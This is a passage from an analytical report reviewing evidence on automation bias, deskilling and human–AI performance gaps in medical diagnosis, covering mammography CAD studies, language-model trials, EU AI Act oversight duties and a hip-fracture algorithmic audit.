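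A study's average can hide such effects. The British trial found no significant difference between reading with CAD and without it. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial's data by reader skill and cancer difficulty. It measured skill as sensitivity + specificity − 1, and difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer without CAD. The 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with CAD than without it, but the six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7).

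The best readers lost the most because weaker readers would have missed many of the hard cancers anyway. The evidence for this loss is weak. Six readers and 15 cancers make only 90 readings, so the 14.5-point loss amounts to about 13 readings. The researchers also set the cut-offs for skill and difficulty after looking at the data.

### Wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

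Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, were correct for 82.3% when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than their more experienced colleagues to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

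These figures compare readings with correct AI suggestions to readings with incorrect ones. They don't show how accurate the readers were without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the inexperienced group's accuracy to 79.7%. If so, incorrect suggestions lowered it by less than 60 points relative to reading alone.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did measure unaided performance in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients in acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the study randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, 226 to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

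AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own and 75.9% of the time with a standard model's predictions. With a systematically biased model's predictions, their accuracy fell to 61.7%, about 11 points lower than on their own. The biased model resembles a system with a weak subclass, since it errs repeatedly on the same kind of patient.

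Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unmodified for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other.

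The group with clean advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those scores average all six cases, so if the three clean cases were unaffected, the loss on the three faulty ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. This suggests that the loss was larger among those who did.

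A smaller simulation found that some doctors resist bad advice almost completely. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictitious breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Wrong estimates reduced early-stage residents' accuracy in deciding what to do next from 77.3% to 45.3% overall, and from 92% to 48% on malignant cases. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

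This doesn't necessarily contradict the drop among Dratsch's very experienced radiologists. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. A trained reader can probably reject a wrong estimate more easily when a written report plainly contradicts it than when they have to interpret a mammogram themselves.

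### Why doctors defer

The most common explanation is that accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. Taib's eye tracking gives this some support. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone, and individual fixations became slightly shorter when the AI was wrong. But these changes are only a few percent, while sensitivity fell by almost half. The readers may have looked in the wrong places, or looked at the tumour and dismissed it, and an average fixation rate can't distinguish between the two. Effort also matters when doctors check an answer, because people defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to verify independently, according to Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

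Trust built by earlier correct advice is another plausible cause. Dratsch's team began with ten correct suggestions to make the AI credible, and Alberdi's readers had previously used a version of the test in which CAD missed only about 30% of cancers. Neither experiment included a comparison group without that history. An experiment described in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* varied the order in which physicians saw right and wrong suggestions, and the order made no difference to whether they accepted later ones. Trust may matter, but the evidence that a run of good advice creates it is weak.

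Time pressure may increase automation bias, but the bias can occur without it. Van Zyl cites reviews that found more automation bias under time pressure, and the editorial that accompanied Jabbour's study predicted that busy clinics would make such errors worse. But Qazi's physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and still followed bad advice.

Doctors show some of this deference to human advisers too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. Following a usually reliable adviser is often sensible, particularly for a doctor who is unsure. But a doctor learns how reliable a system is on average, and nothing on the screen shows when a patient belongs to a subclass on which the system often fails.

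### How reliance passes on a weakness

Suppose an AI system is right on a share a of the cases in a subclass. Its users reach the right answer on a share r of the cases where it is right, and on a share w of the cases where it is wrong. Then

accuracy on the subclass = a·r + (1 − a)·w

Dratsch's experimental results can serve as an illustration but not as a forecast for any hospital, because the suggestions were artificial and nobody measured r and w separately for each subclass.

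| Radiologists | r | w | Accuracy if a = 0.95 | If a = 0.80 | If a = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 77% | 68% | 50% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78% | 70% | 53% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80% | 75% | 64% |

The difference r − w measures how much a fall in the AI's accuracy lowers the doctors' accuracy. If doctors were equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, r − w would be zero and a weak subclass would do no harm. For the inexperienced readers it is 60 points, so each 10-point fall in the AI's accuracy lowers theirs by 6 points. For the very experienced readers, the same fall lowers accuracy by 3.7 points.

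A subset test measures a for each subclass, which for diseased cases is the sensitivity s from the weighted average. But a standalone test involves no doctors, so it cannot measure r or w. Two systems could have identical subset results, including an a of 80% on an aggressive cancer, and the same r of 80% on that cancer, but differ in w. If w is 60% for one, perhaps because its mistakes are easy to spot, and 20% for the other, doctors will find 76% of those cancers with the first and 68% with the second.

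A reader study with the AI switched on could measure r and w, but a good system gives few wrong answers to study. If it is right on 90% of a subclass, a test set with 139 cases of that subclass contains only about 14 that it gets wrong. Adding more doctors does not add more of these cases. Researchers get around this by planting errors, as Dratsch and Qazi did, and a developer could do the same before release.

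Measuring w on common cases and applying it to a rare subclass would also be risky. Earlier work by Povyakalo's team indicated that CAD tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed. If so, w is likely to be low in the same subclasses where a is low, because doctors are less able to correct the system's errors there. High overall accuracy could even lower w by giving doctors better reason to trust the system. The experiments so far have not tested this directly.

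Whether the AI helps on a subclass depends on one more quantity, the accuracy b of doctors working alone. The AI improves on that only if

a > (b − w) / (r − w)

Treating the standard model in Jabbour's study as an AI that is always right and the biased model as one that is always wrong gives a rough threshold of (73.0 − 61.7) / (75.9 − 61.7), or about 80%. The AI would then help on subclasses where it was right more often than that and do harm on the rest. The real models were probably not so uniformly right or wrong, so this figure is also only an illustration.

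### Good advice that doctors ignore, and studies where AI helps

Dratsch's results are also evidence of under-reliance, the failure to follow good advice. When the suggested category was correct, inexperienced radiologists still chose a different one for about 20% of mammograms, and very experienced radiologists for 18%.

Under-reliance may have been a bigger problem than over-reliance in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial tested neither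 explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks.

The best evidence of benefit comes from tasks in which the AI points to something a doctor can quickly check. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, sensitivity for breast cancer was 80.5% with AI-supported reading and 73.8% with standard reading. Automation bias may have occurred in both trials, but the gains outweighed any harm it caused.

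AI support makes doctors more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues cite a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect support pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. AI probably affects attention in a similar way. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported on another eye-tracking study in which AI improved cancer detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. That shift of attention becomes a disadvantage when a cancer lies outside the marked areas.

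Taib's numbers can be used to estimate when an AI does more harm than good. Suppose that readers using the AI find 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers it misses than they would unaided. If the AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, the readers lose 3.2 cancers, which they can make up by finding 3.6 points more of the other 90. In a subclass where the AI misses half the cancers, they lose 16 per 100 and would need to find 32 points more of the rest to compensate. They can't do this if they already found over 68% of the rest unaided. A trial that reports an overall benefit may therefore include a rare subclass whose patients would have been safer without the AI.

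All the main experiments used unrealistically high error rates. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of Dratsch's main set, half the cases in Qazi's faulty-advice condition, and 47% of Taib's cases. Total harm would be smaller in practice because good systems make fewer errors. But readers who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious, so each error could be more likely to mislead a doctor in a clinic, where errors are rare. Alberdi's team worried about this and tried to disguise how many cancers the software was missing. No patient was at stake in any of these experiments. The studies show that doctors are susceptible to automation bias, but Sánchez is right not to treat their percentages as estimates for routine care.

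### What remedies have achieved

Jabbour's team tested the common hope that doctors will catch a system's mistakes if they can see its reasons, by randomly assigning some clinicians to see image-based explanations with the AI's predictions. With the biased model, accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and accuracy with explanations was still 9 points below the unaided level. The radiologists in Dratsch's study also followed wrong advice, although their interface could display a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image.

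One reason may be that these explanations are usually approximations computed after the prediction, and they may not match how the model reached its answer. Liu and colleagues report that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Having doctors read the images before they see the AI's output seems the most direct way to prevent omission errors, since a doctor who has already found a cancer shouldn't dismiss it because the software marks nothing. The ImageChecker's instructions required this, and Alberdi's readers had been told to look at the films in the normal way first, but they still did worse than readers without CAD. Some may have skipped or rushed the first look, and others may have changed their minds afterwards.

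An instruction is a weak form of this remedy. A hospital could instead make the software withhold its output until the doctor has entered a decision, and require a reason for any later change. DEFT-AI, a framework for supervising trainees that Liu and colleagues describe, has trainees state their own reasoning before they see the AI's recommendation. Neither the enforced version nor DEFT-AI has results comparable to Alberdi's, and both would take up some of the time AI is supposed to save.

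**Displayed confidence.** After his experiment, Dratsch proposed showing users the probability of each output, along with teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The strongest result for any remedy so far comes from a trial of this general kind, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the design resembled Qazi's, but here both groups saw the errors, and the treatment group also saw two warnings. One stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different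 families.

The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial combined the two warnings, so it can't show which helped. The traffic light was also more like a second opinion than a measure of the system's own confidence. It should work well on planted errors, which other models are unlikely to share. If all the models make the same mistake, as they might with a rare disease, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

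The system's own confidence scores have a similar limit. A detector that has learned to recognise collapsed lungs by their chest drains may give a low score to a collapsed lung without a drain, and displaying that score would falsely reassure the doctor. In the residents' simulation, the misleading information was a displayed percentage.

Physicians in Qazi's trial were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had received the training, the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. Specialist skill seems to offer more protection than knowledge about AI. In both Dratsch's experiment and the residents' simulation, wrong advice affected the more experienced readers less. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, while early-stage residents gave them 3. Povyakalo's reanalysis is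 the exception, because the best readers' performance fell most on hard cancers.

Taib's team suggests that vendors lower the threshold at which their software marks a finding, so that it misses fewer cancers, since readers seem better at dismissing false marks than at noticing cancers the software didn't mark. But a lower threshold produces more marks, and the readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over cases with none. The history of CAD also suggests that radiologists who see too many false marks stop paying attention to the correct ones.

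This tension affects every remedy. Teaching doctors to distrust a system may raise w but lower r, which could leave patients worse off in a subclass where the AI is usually right. A trial that includes only faulty advice would make such a remedy look successful. The nudge trial avoided this by including correct recommendations in half its cases.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most AI-enabled medical devices. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it.

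These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. According to Sánchez, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since errors still misled the trained physicians in Qazi's trial. The article does not limit how often users may follow wrong advice or expressly require a provider to measure this. Sánchez points out that a hospital can satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop by having someone countersign a recommendation without examining it. He suggests recording how often clinicians override the system, but a low rate could mean either that they accept everything or that the system is usually right.

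### Loss of skill

Besides automation bias, which affects doctors while the AI is running, AI use may cause deskilling, a loss of skill that would show up when the AI is switched off. The main evidence for deskilling is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Sánchez, of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. It covered only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for routine use. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

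The 95% interval for this 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other causes are harder to exclude because the study was not randomised. Once a centre has AI, its doctors may use it for some kinds of patient more than others, which would change who remains in the group without it. The season or the workload may also have changed. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences, but three months is a short period. Nobody knows whether the doctors would recover after some practice without AI. Van Zyl calls this a landmark study and the first real-world documentation of AI-induced deskilling, but Sánchez's description of it as an early signal fits the design better.

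Liu and colleagues distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI before learning to do the task themselves. Never-skilling is plausible, given how strongly wrong advice affected the early-stage residents, but a single simulation can't show what years of training with AI would do.

If doctors do lose skill, the effect isn't limited to days when the system is down. Doctors also rely on their own ability when the AI is wrong, so w may decline over the years even if the software never changes. Later reader studies would also become harder to interpret. A developer who tests a new system against doctors accustomed to AI, but working without it for the test, would be comparing it with doctors whose unaided skill had declined.

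## Language models tested alone and tested with their users

A language model works from text that somebody has to write, and that person may not know which details matter, whereas an image-reading system receives the same X-ray whoever sends it. Many of these writers are patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys suggesting that one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month.

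### Why a schema cannot cover free text

Experts can write a schema of topics for a medical chatbot. For example, they might divide "headache" into migraine, tension headache and bleeding around the brain, and mark the last as a subset of concern. But they can't list all the messages that patients will send. If ten facts about a headache matter to the diagnosis, and a patient can mention or omit each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions of the same illness, before counting differences in wording or mistakes. The model's first reply also affects what the patient writes next, so the number of possible messages grows as the conversation goes on.

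In the formula for reliance, a is the AI's accuracy on a subclass, which a tester could measure without involving a doctor. But with a language model, a also depends on the user, so a subset test that uses complete case descriptions measures a for a user who leaves out no details.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean's team ran a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants read one or two of ten scenarios, on conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and imagined having the symptoms. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Naming any condition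 on that list counted as correct.

One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

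| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The groups using a language model identified a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group, which searched the web, chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Those odds still imply that it identified one in fewer than half of cases. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

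The 60-point gap between the models alone and their users is probably somewhat inflated. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and an answer counted as correct if any one of them matched. If the models listed more when working alone, they had more chances to be right.

The gap was much smaller for the level of care, which determines whether someone calls an ambulance. The models did badly on this even without users, answering correctly 56% of the time, while participants overall were right 43% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

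### Where the conversations failed

Some of the loss occurred before the models gave their advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

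The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

The rest of the loss came after the models had given good advice. Even if every correct final answer had come from the model, participants would have kept a relevant condition in only about half of the conversations that mentioned one (34.5 / 69). The true share is probably lower, since some participants must have known the answer already. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking suggestions at random.

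This limits what better questioning could achieve by itself. If the models had drawn out enough information to mention a relevant condition 95% of the time, and users had still kept it in only half of those cases, the success rate would have been about 48%. To do much better, users would also need help telling the right suggestion from the wrong ones.

### Exam questions and simulated users

Bean's team also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. In effect, they ran a subset test by topic, matching 236 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, to the ten scenarios by condition. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%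 on the scenario.

Some topics had too few questions for a reliable score (tinnitus had six), which would weaken any correlation. But the shortage of questions does not explain why participants scored so much lower overall.

Testing a model with a simulated user seems closer to real use than testing it alone. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three models about a given scenario. They ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Compared with the models tested alone, the simulation reproduced more than half of the drop seen with real users in naming conditions, but none of the drop in choosing the level of care.

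The simulated users were worse at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. If they predicted human results perfectly, a scenario that was 10 points easier for them would also be 10 points easier for people. For choosing the level of care, it was only 2 to 3 points easier, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, but their intervals all exclude a one-to-one match. The simulated users also varied less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

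Like artificial images, simulated patients are therefore more useful for finding failures cheaply than for ruling them out.

### Doctors with a language model

Doctors know which symptoms matter, but they scored only slightly higher with GPT-4 than without it in the best-known test, which is now mostly of historical interest. In that trial, mentioned earlier, 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran it in late 2023 and gave the physicians an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The 95% interval for the 2-point difference ran from −4 to 8, and the researchers estimated that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

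All 22 physicians with surviving transcripts had used the program, so failure to open it does not explain the result. The 16-point advantage is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30, because it rests on three runs through six cases. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4 beforehand, while the physicians had to write their own. The scoring gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which probably favours a model that can write at length in seconds over a doctor with ten minutes per case.

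Later trials were more favourable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a similar experiment in which 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five cases. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of research up to June 2025, could combine overall scores for diagnosis and management from only two studies. The average gain was 4.9 points, but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41, a range too wide for a hospital to plan around.

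The physicians in these trials received each case already written up, but in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, thirteen Spanish family doctors had to obtain the facts themselves by questioning patients simulated by GPT-4o. They held 260 spoken consultations, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. In about half the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The assistant could not see the written case, so it had only the information that the doctor's questions brought out.

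The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. These included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The gain in listing the right diagnosis first was smaller and not statistically significant. Doctors with the assistant were about as accurate as the assistant alone, so this study did not reproduce the large gap that Goh's team found. However, its sample was too small to rule out such a gap.

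The study also had a good control for the effect of wrong suggestions. The assistant ran silently in the background of the unaided consultations, so the researchers could see how often doctors made the same mistake without having seen it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 57% of consultations where it was visible and 40% where it was hidden. Without the hidden suggestions, the researchers might have attributed the whole 57% to automation bias. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, but even doctors who couldn't see the suggestions often failed on the same cases as the assistant, as readers and CAD seem to have done in mammography. That makes doctors a poor safeguard against those errors.

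The assistant appeared to help by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and to do slight harm on the easiest quarter. This pattern is partly an artefact, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that unaided doctors in the same study got wrong. Any case those doctors missed through bad luck therefore counted as hard, and the assisted doctors would have done better on it even without the assistant.

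There are other reasons for caution about the main result. The unaided doctors could not look anything up, unlike those in Goh's trial, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker. The patients were also simulated, and Bean's results give little reason to assume real patients would answer the same way.

### A trial in working clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most consultations are with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 of these officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The assistant read the record as the officer typed and showed a green,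 yellow or red signal with advice, so the officer didn't have to write a question for it. Its advice still depended on what the officer had asked the patient and written down.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere and having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference may have changed because patients were unevenly distributed across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group.

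The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is quite possible. They found no sign that the assistant had harmed anyone, but with 33 deaths and hospital admissions in total, the trial could not have detected a rare harm.

Expert reviewers rated the AI group's notes higher, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. Agweyu and colleagues interpret this as better care, but officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may only show that GPT-4o writes good notes. Prescribing for fever did not measurably improve.

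The red alerts show that good advice can fail to change care. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. The officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. Testing GPT-4o alone on the same records would have produced the 92% figure but would not have shown how often officers followed the advice.

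Staff might not use a tool unless it runs automatically. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier evaluation at the same 16 clinics, reports that clinicians used an AI tool in 47% of 78,366 consultations. In the evaluation's last month, they used it in 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another.

### Whether the results apply to current models

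These studies support only the limited conclusion that a buyer can't tell from a model's score alone how well people will do with it. They don't provide a standard amount to subtract from the score, because the gap varied. On naming conditions, the public scored 60 points below the models, while the Spanish doctors roughly matched their assistant. Apart from the work at Penda, the studies are also simulations, which have their own version of the laboratory effect. Participants reading symptoms from a page are not in pain or frightened, and they can't notice a new symptom halfway through the conversation.

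The models are also old. Goh's team used GPT-4, and the copilot and Penda studies used GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both. The newest model in the experiments described so far is ChatGPT-5.1, used in the trial of warnings about faulty advice. That trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the model helped.

Newer models could improve the choice of care considerably, since the older models in Bean's study got it wrong almost half the time even with all the facts. More medical knowledge would do little for naming conditions, because those models already managed 95% alone. To help users much more, a newer model would have to hold better conversations, perhaps by asking for missing symptoms or committing to one clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would do any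 better with them. A developer could find out by repeating the experiment, for which Bean's team took about two months and paid each participant £2.25.

Few researchers have run trials with real patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those (0.4% of the total) were prospective randomised trials. Most of the rest used simulated scenarios or exam-style tasks. The counts may be slightly off because the reviewers used language models to help sort the papers, and the review period ended before the Penda trial appeared.

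Individual diseases have been studied even less. For *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) did a non-systematic search of work up to December 2025 and found no randomised evaluation of a language model, or any similar general-purpose model, in routine diabetes care. They did find a planned trial of a language-model tool for managing diabetes, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats, but it had not begun recruiting when they checked in August 2026.

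## What more can be tested before release

After subset testing, a developer can look for patterns in the system's mistakes, run it on a hospital's current patients without showing doctors its output, and measure what doctors do when it is wrong. These steps need more people and time than subset testing, and together they partly address all four gaps.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, turned the error audit into a full procedure, which a developer or a hospital can carry out. The auditor needs labelled test cases, the results of earlier tests, a description of the training data and some way to run new cases through the system. Access to the code or the training images is useful but not essential. The work goes roughly like this:

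1. **Scoping.** The auditor writes down what the system is for, how it should improve care, and which outcomes are so bad that they must never happen.
2. **Mapping.** The auditor traces a patient's path through the clinic, lists what could go wrong at each point, and ranks the risks by severity and frequency. The ranking can also include how likely staff are to notice a failure before it does harm.
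3. **Collecting material.** This includes a record of which cases the developer excluded and how each image reaches the model.
4. **Testing.** The auditor reviews the system's errors for common features, measures performance on subgroups, and tries inputs that might break the system. Liu and colleagues cite tests of this last kind in which left-right markers and the position of the patient's shoulders misled a Covid-19 detector.
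5. **Deciding what to do.** A developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can't change the model, but it can add a human check, keep some patients away from the system or stop using it.
6. **Planning the next audit.**

The audit produces a report that ranks the risks and proposes a response to them, but it does not certify the system as safe. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the risk score as a measure of safety, and note that this kind of failure analysis has had problems with reproducibility and completeness in clinical settings. They also leave open who should do the audit, since it requires both clinical and computing skills and few clinicians are trained in both.

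The human check is the weakest of these remedies, given the results of experiments on automation bias. An audit can list automation bias as a risk but does not measure it.

### What the audit of the hip-fracture system found

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) combined an audit of the Adelaide hip-fracture network with a reader study and a test on American data. In the reader study, five radiologists read 400 hip X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. The network's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At its chosen threshold, the network missed nine fractures and gave one false positive. Its sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity was 99.5%, both higher than any doctor in the study achieved.

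Part of this lead came from the scoring. Readers could answer that there was definitely a fracture, that there was none, or that they leaned one way but wanted another scan. The researchers counted every request for another scan as "no fracture" because they wanted to know how many scans the network could save. But a radiologist who suspects a fracture and orders a scan has not missed the fracture. When the researchers counted suspected fractures as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985 (interval 0.958 to 1.000), a range that includes the network's result.

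The external test used 81 hip X-rays from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures. The AUC was 0.980, close to the Adelaide figure. But at the Adelaide threshold of 0.62, the network found only 30 of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75% (95% interval 60% to 86%). This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score is lower at a new hospital, the order stays the same but more fractures fall below the threshold.

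To get the sensitivity back above 95%, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They considered the system clinically unusable at Stanford without a lower threshold. In the thesis version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner and her co-authors say they have no reasonable explanation for the shift. A hospital could choose its own threshold, but it would need labelled local cases to set it and other local cases to check the result.

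The planned subgroup tests found nothing alarming, but they had little chance of doing so because the 400 images included only nine subtle fractures. On these, the network's AUC was 0.964 and the radiologists' was 0.982. This was the only type of fracture on which the radiologists did better. The result is consistent with the network's weakness on subtle fractures in the larger test set, but nine cases were too few to establish that weakness.

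Reviewing the errors was more productive. A radiologist looked at all ten mistakes and noticed that abnormal bones were unusually common among them. The team then searched the 400 images and found six with a severely deformed hip joint or signs of Paget's disease, which disrupts bone growth. The network was wrong on three of those six (50%), compared with 2.5% of all the images.

Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate (the interval runs from 19% to 81%), but the errors are unlikely to have clustered there by chance. If ten errors fell at random among 400 images, three or more would land in a particular group of six about one time in 4,600. The evidence is weaker than these odds because the team defined the group after seeing the errors, but it is still a good reason to collect more X-rays of abnormal hips.

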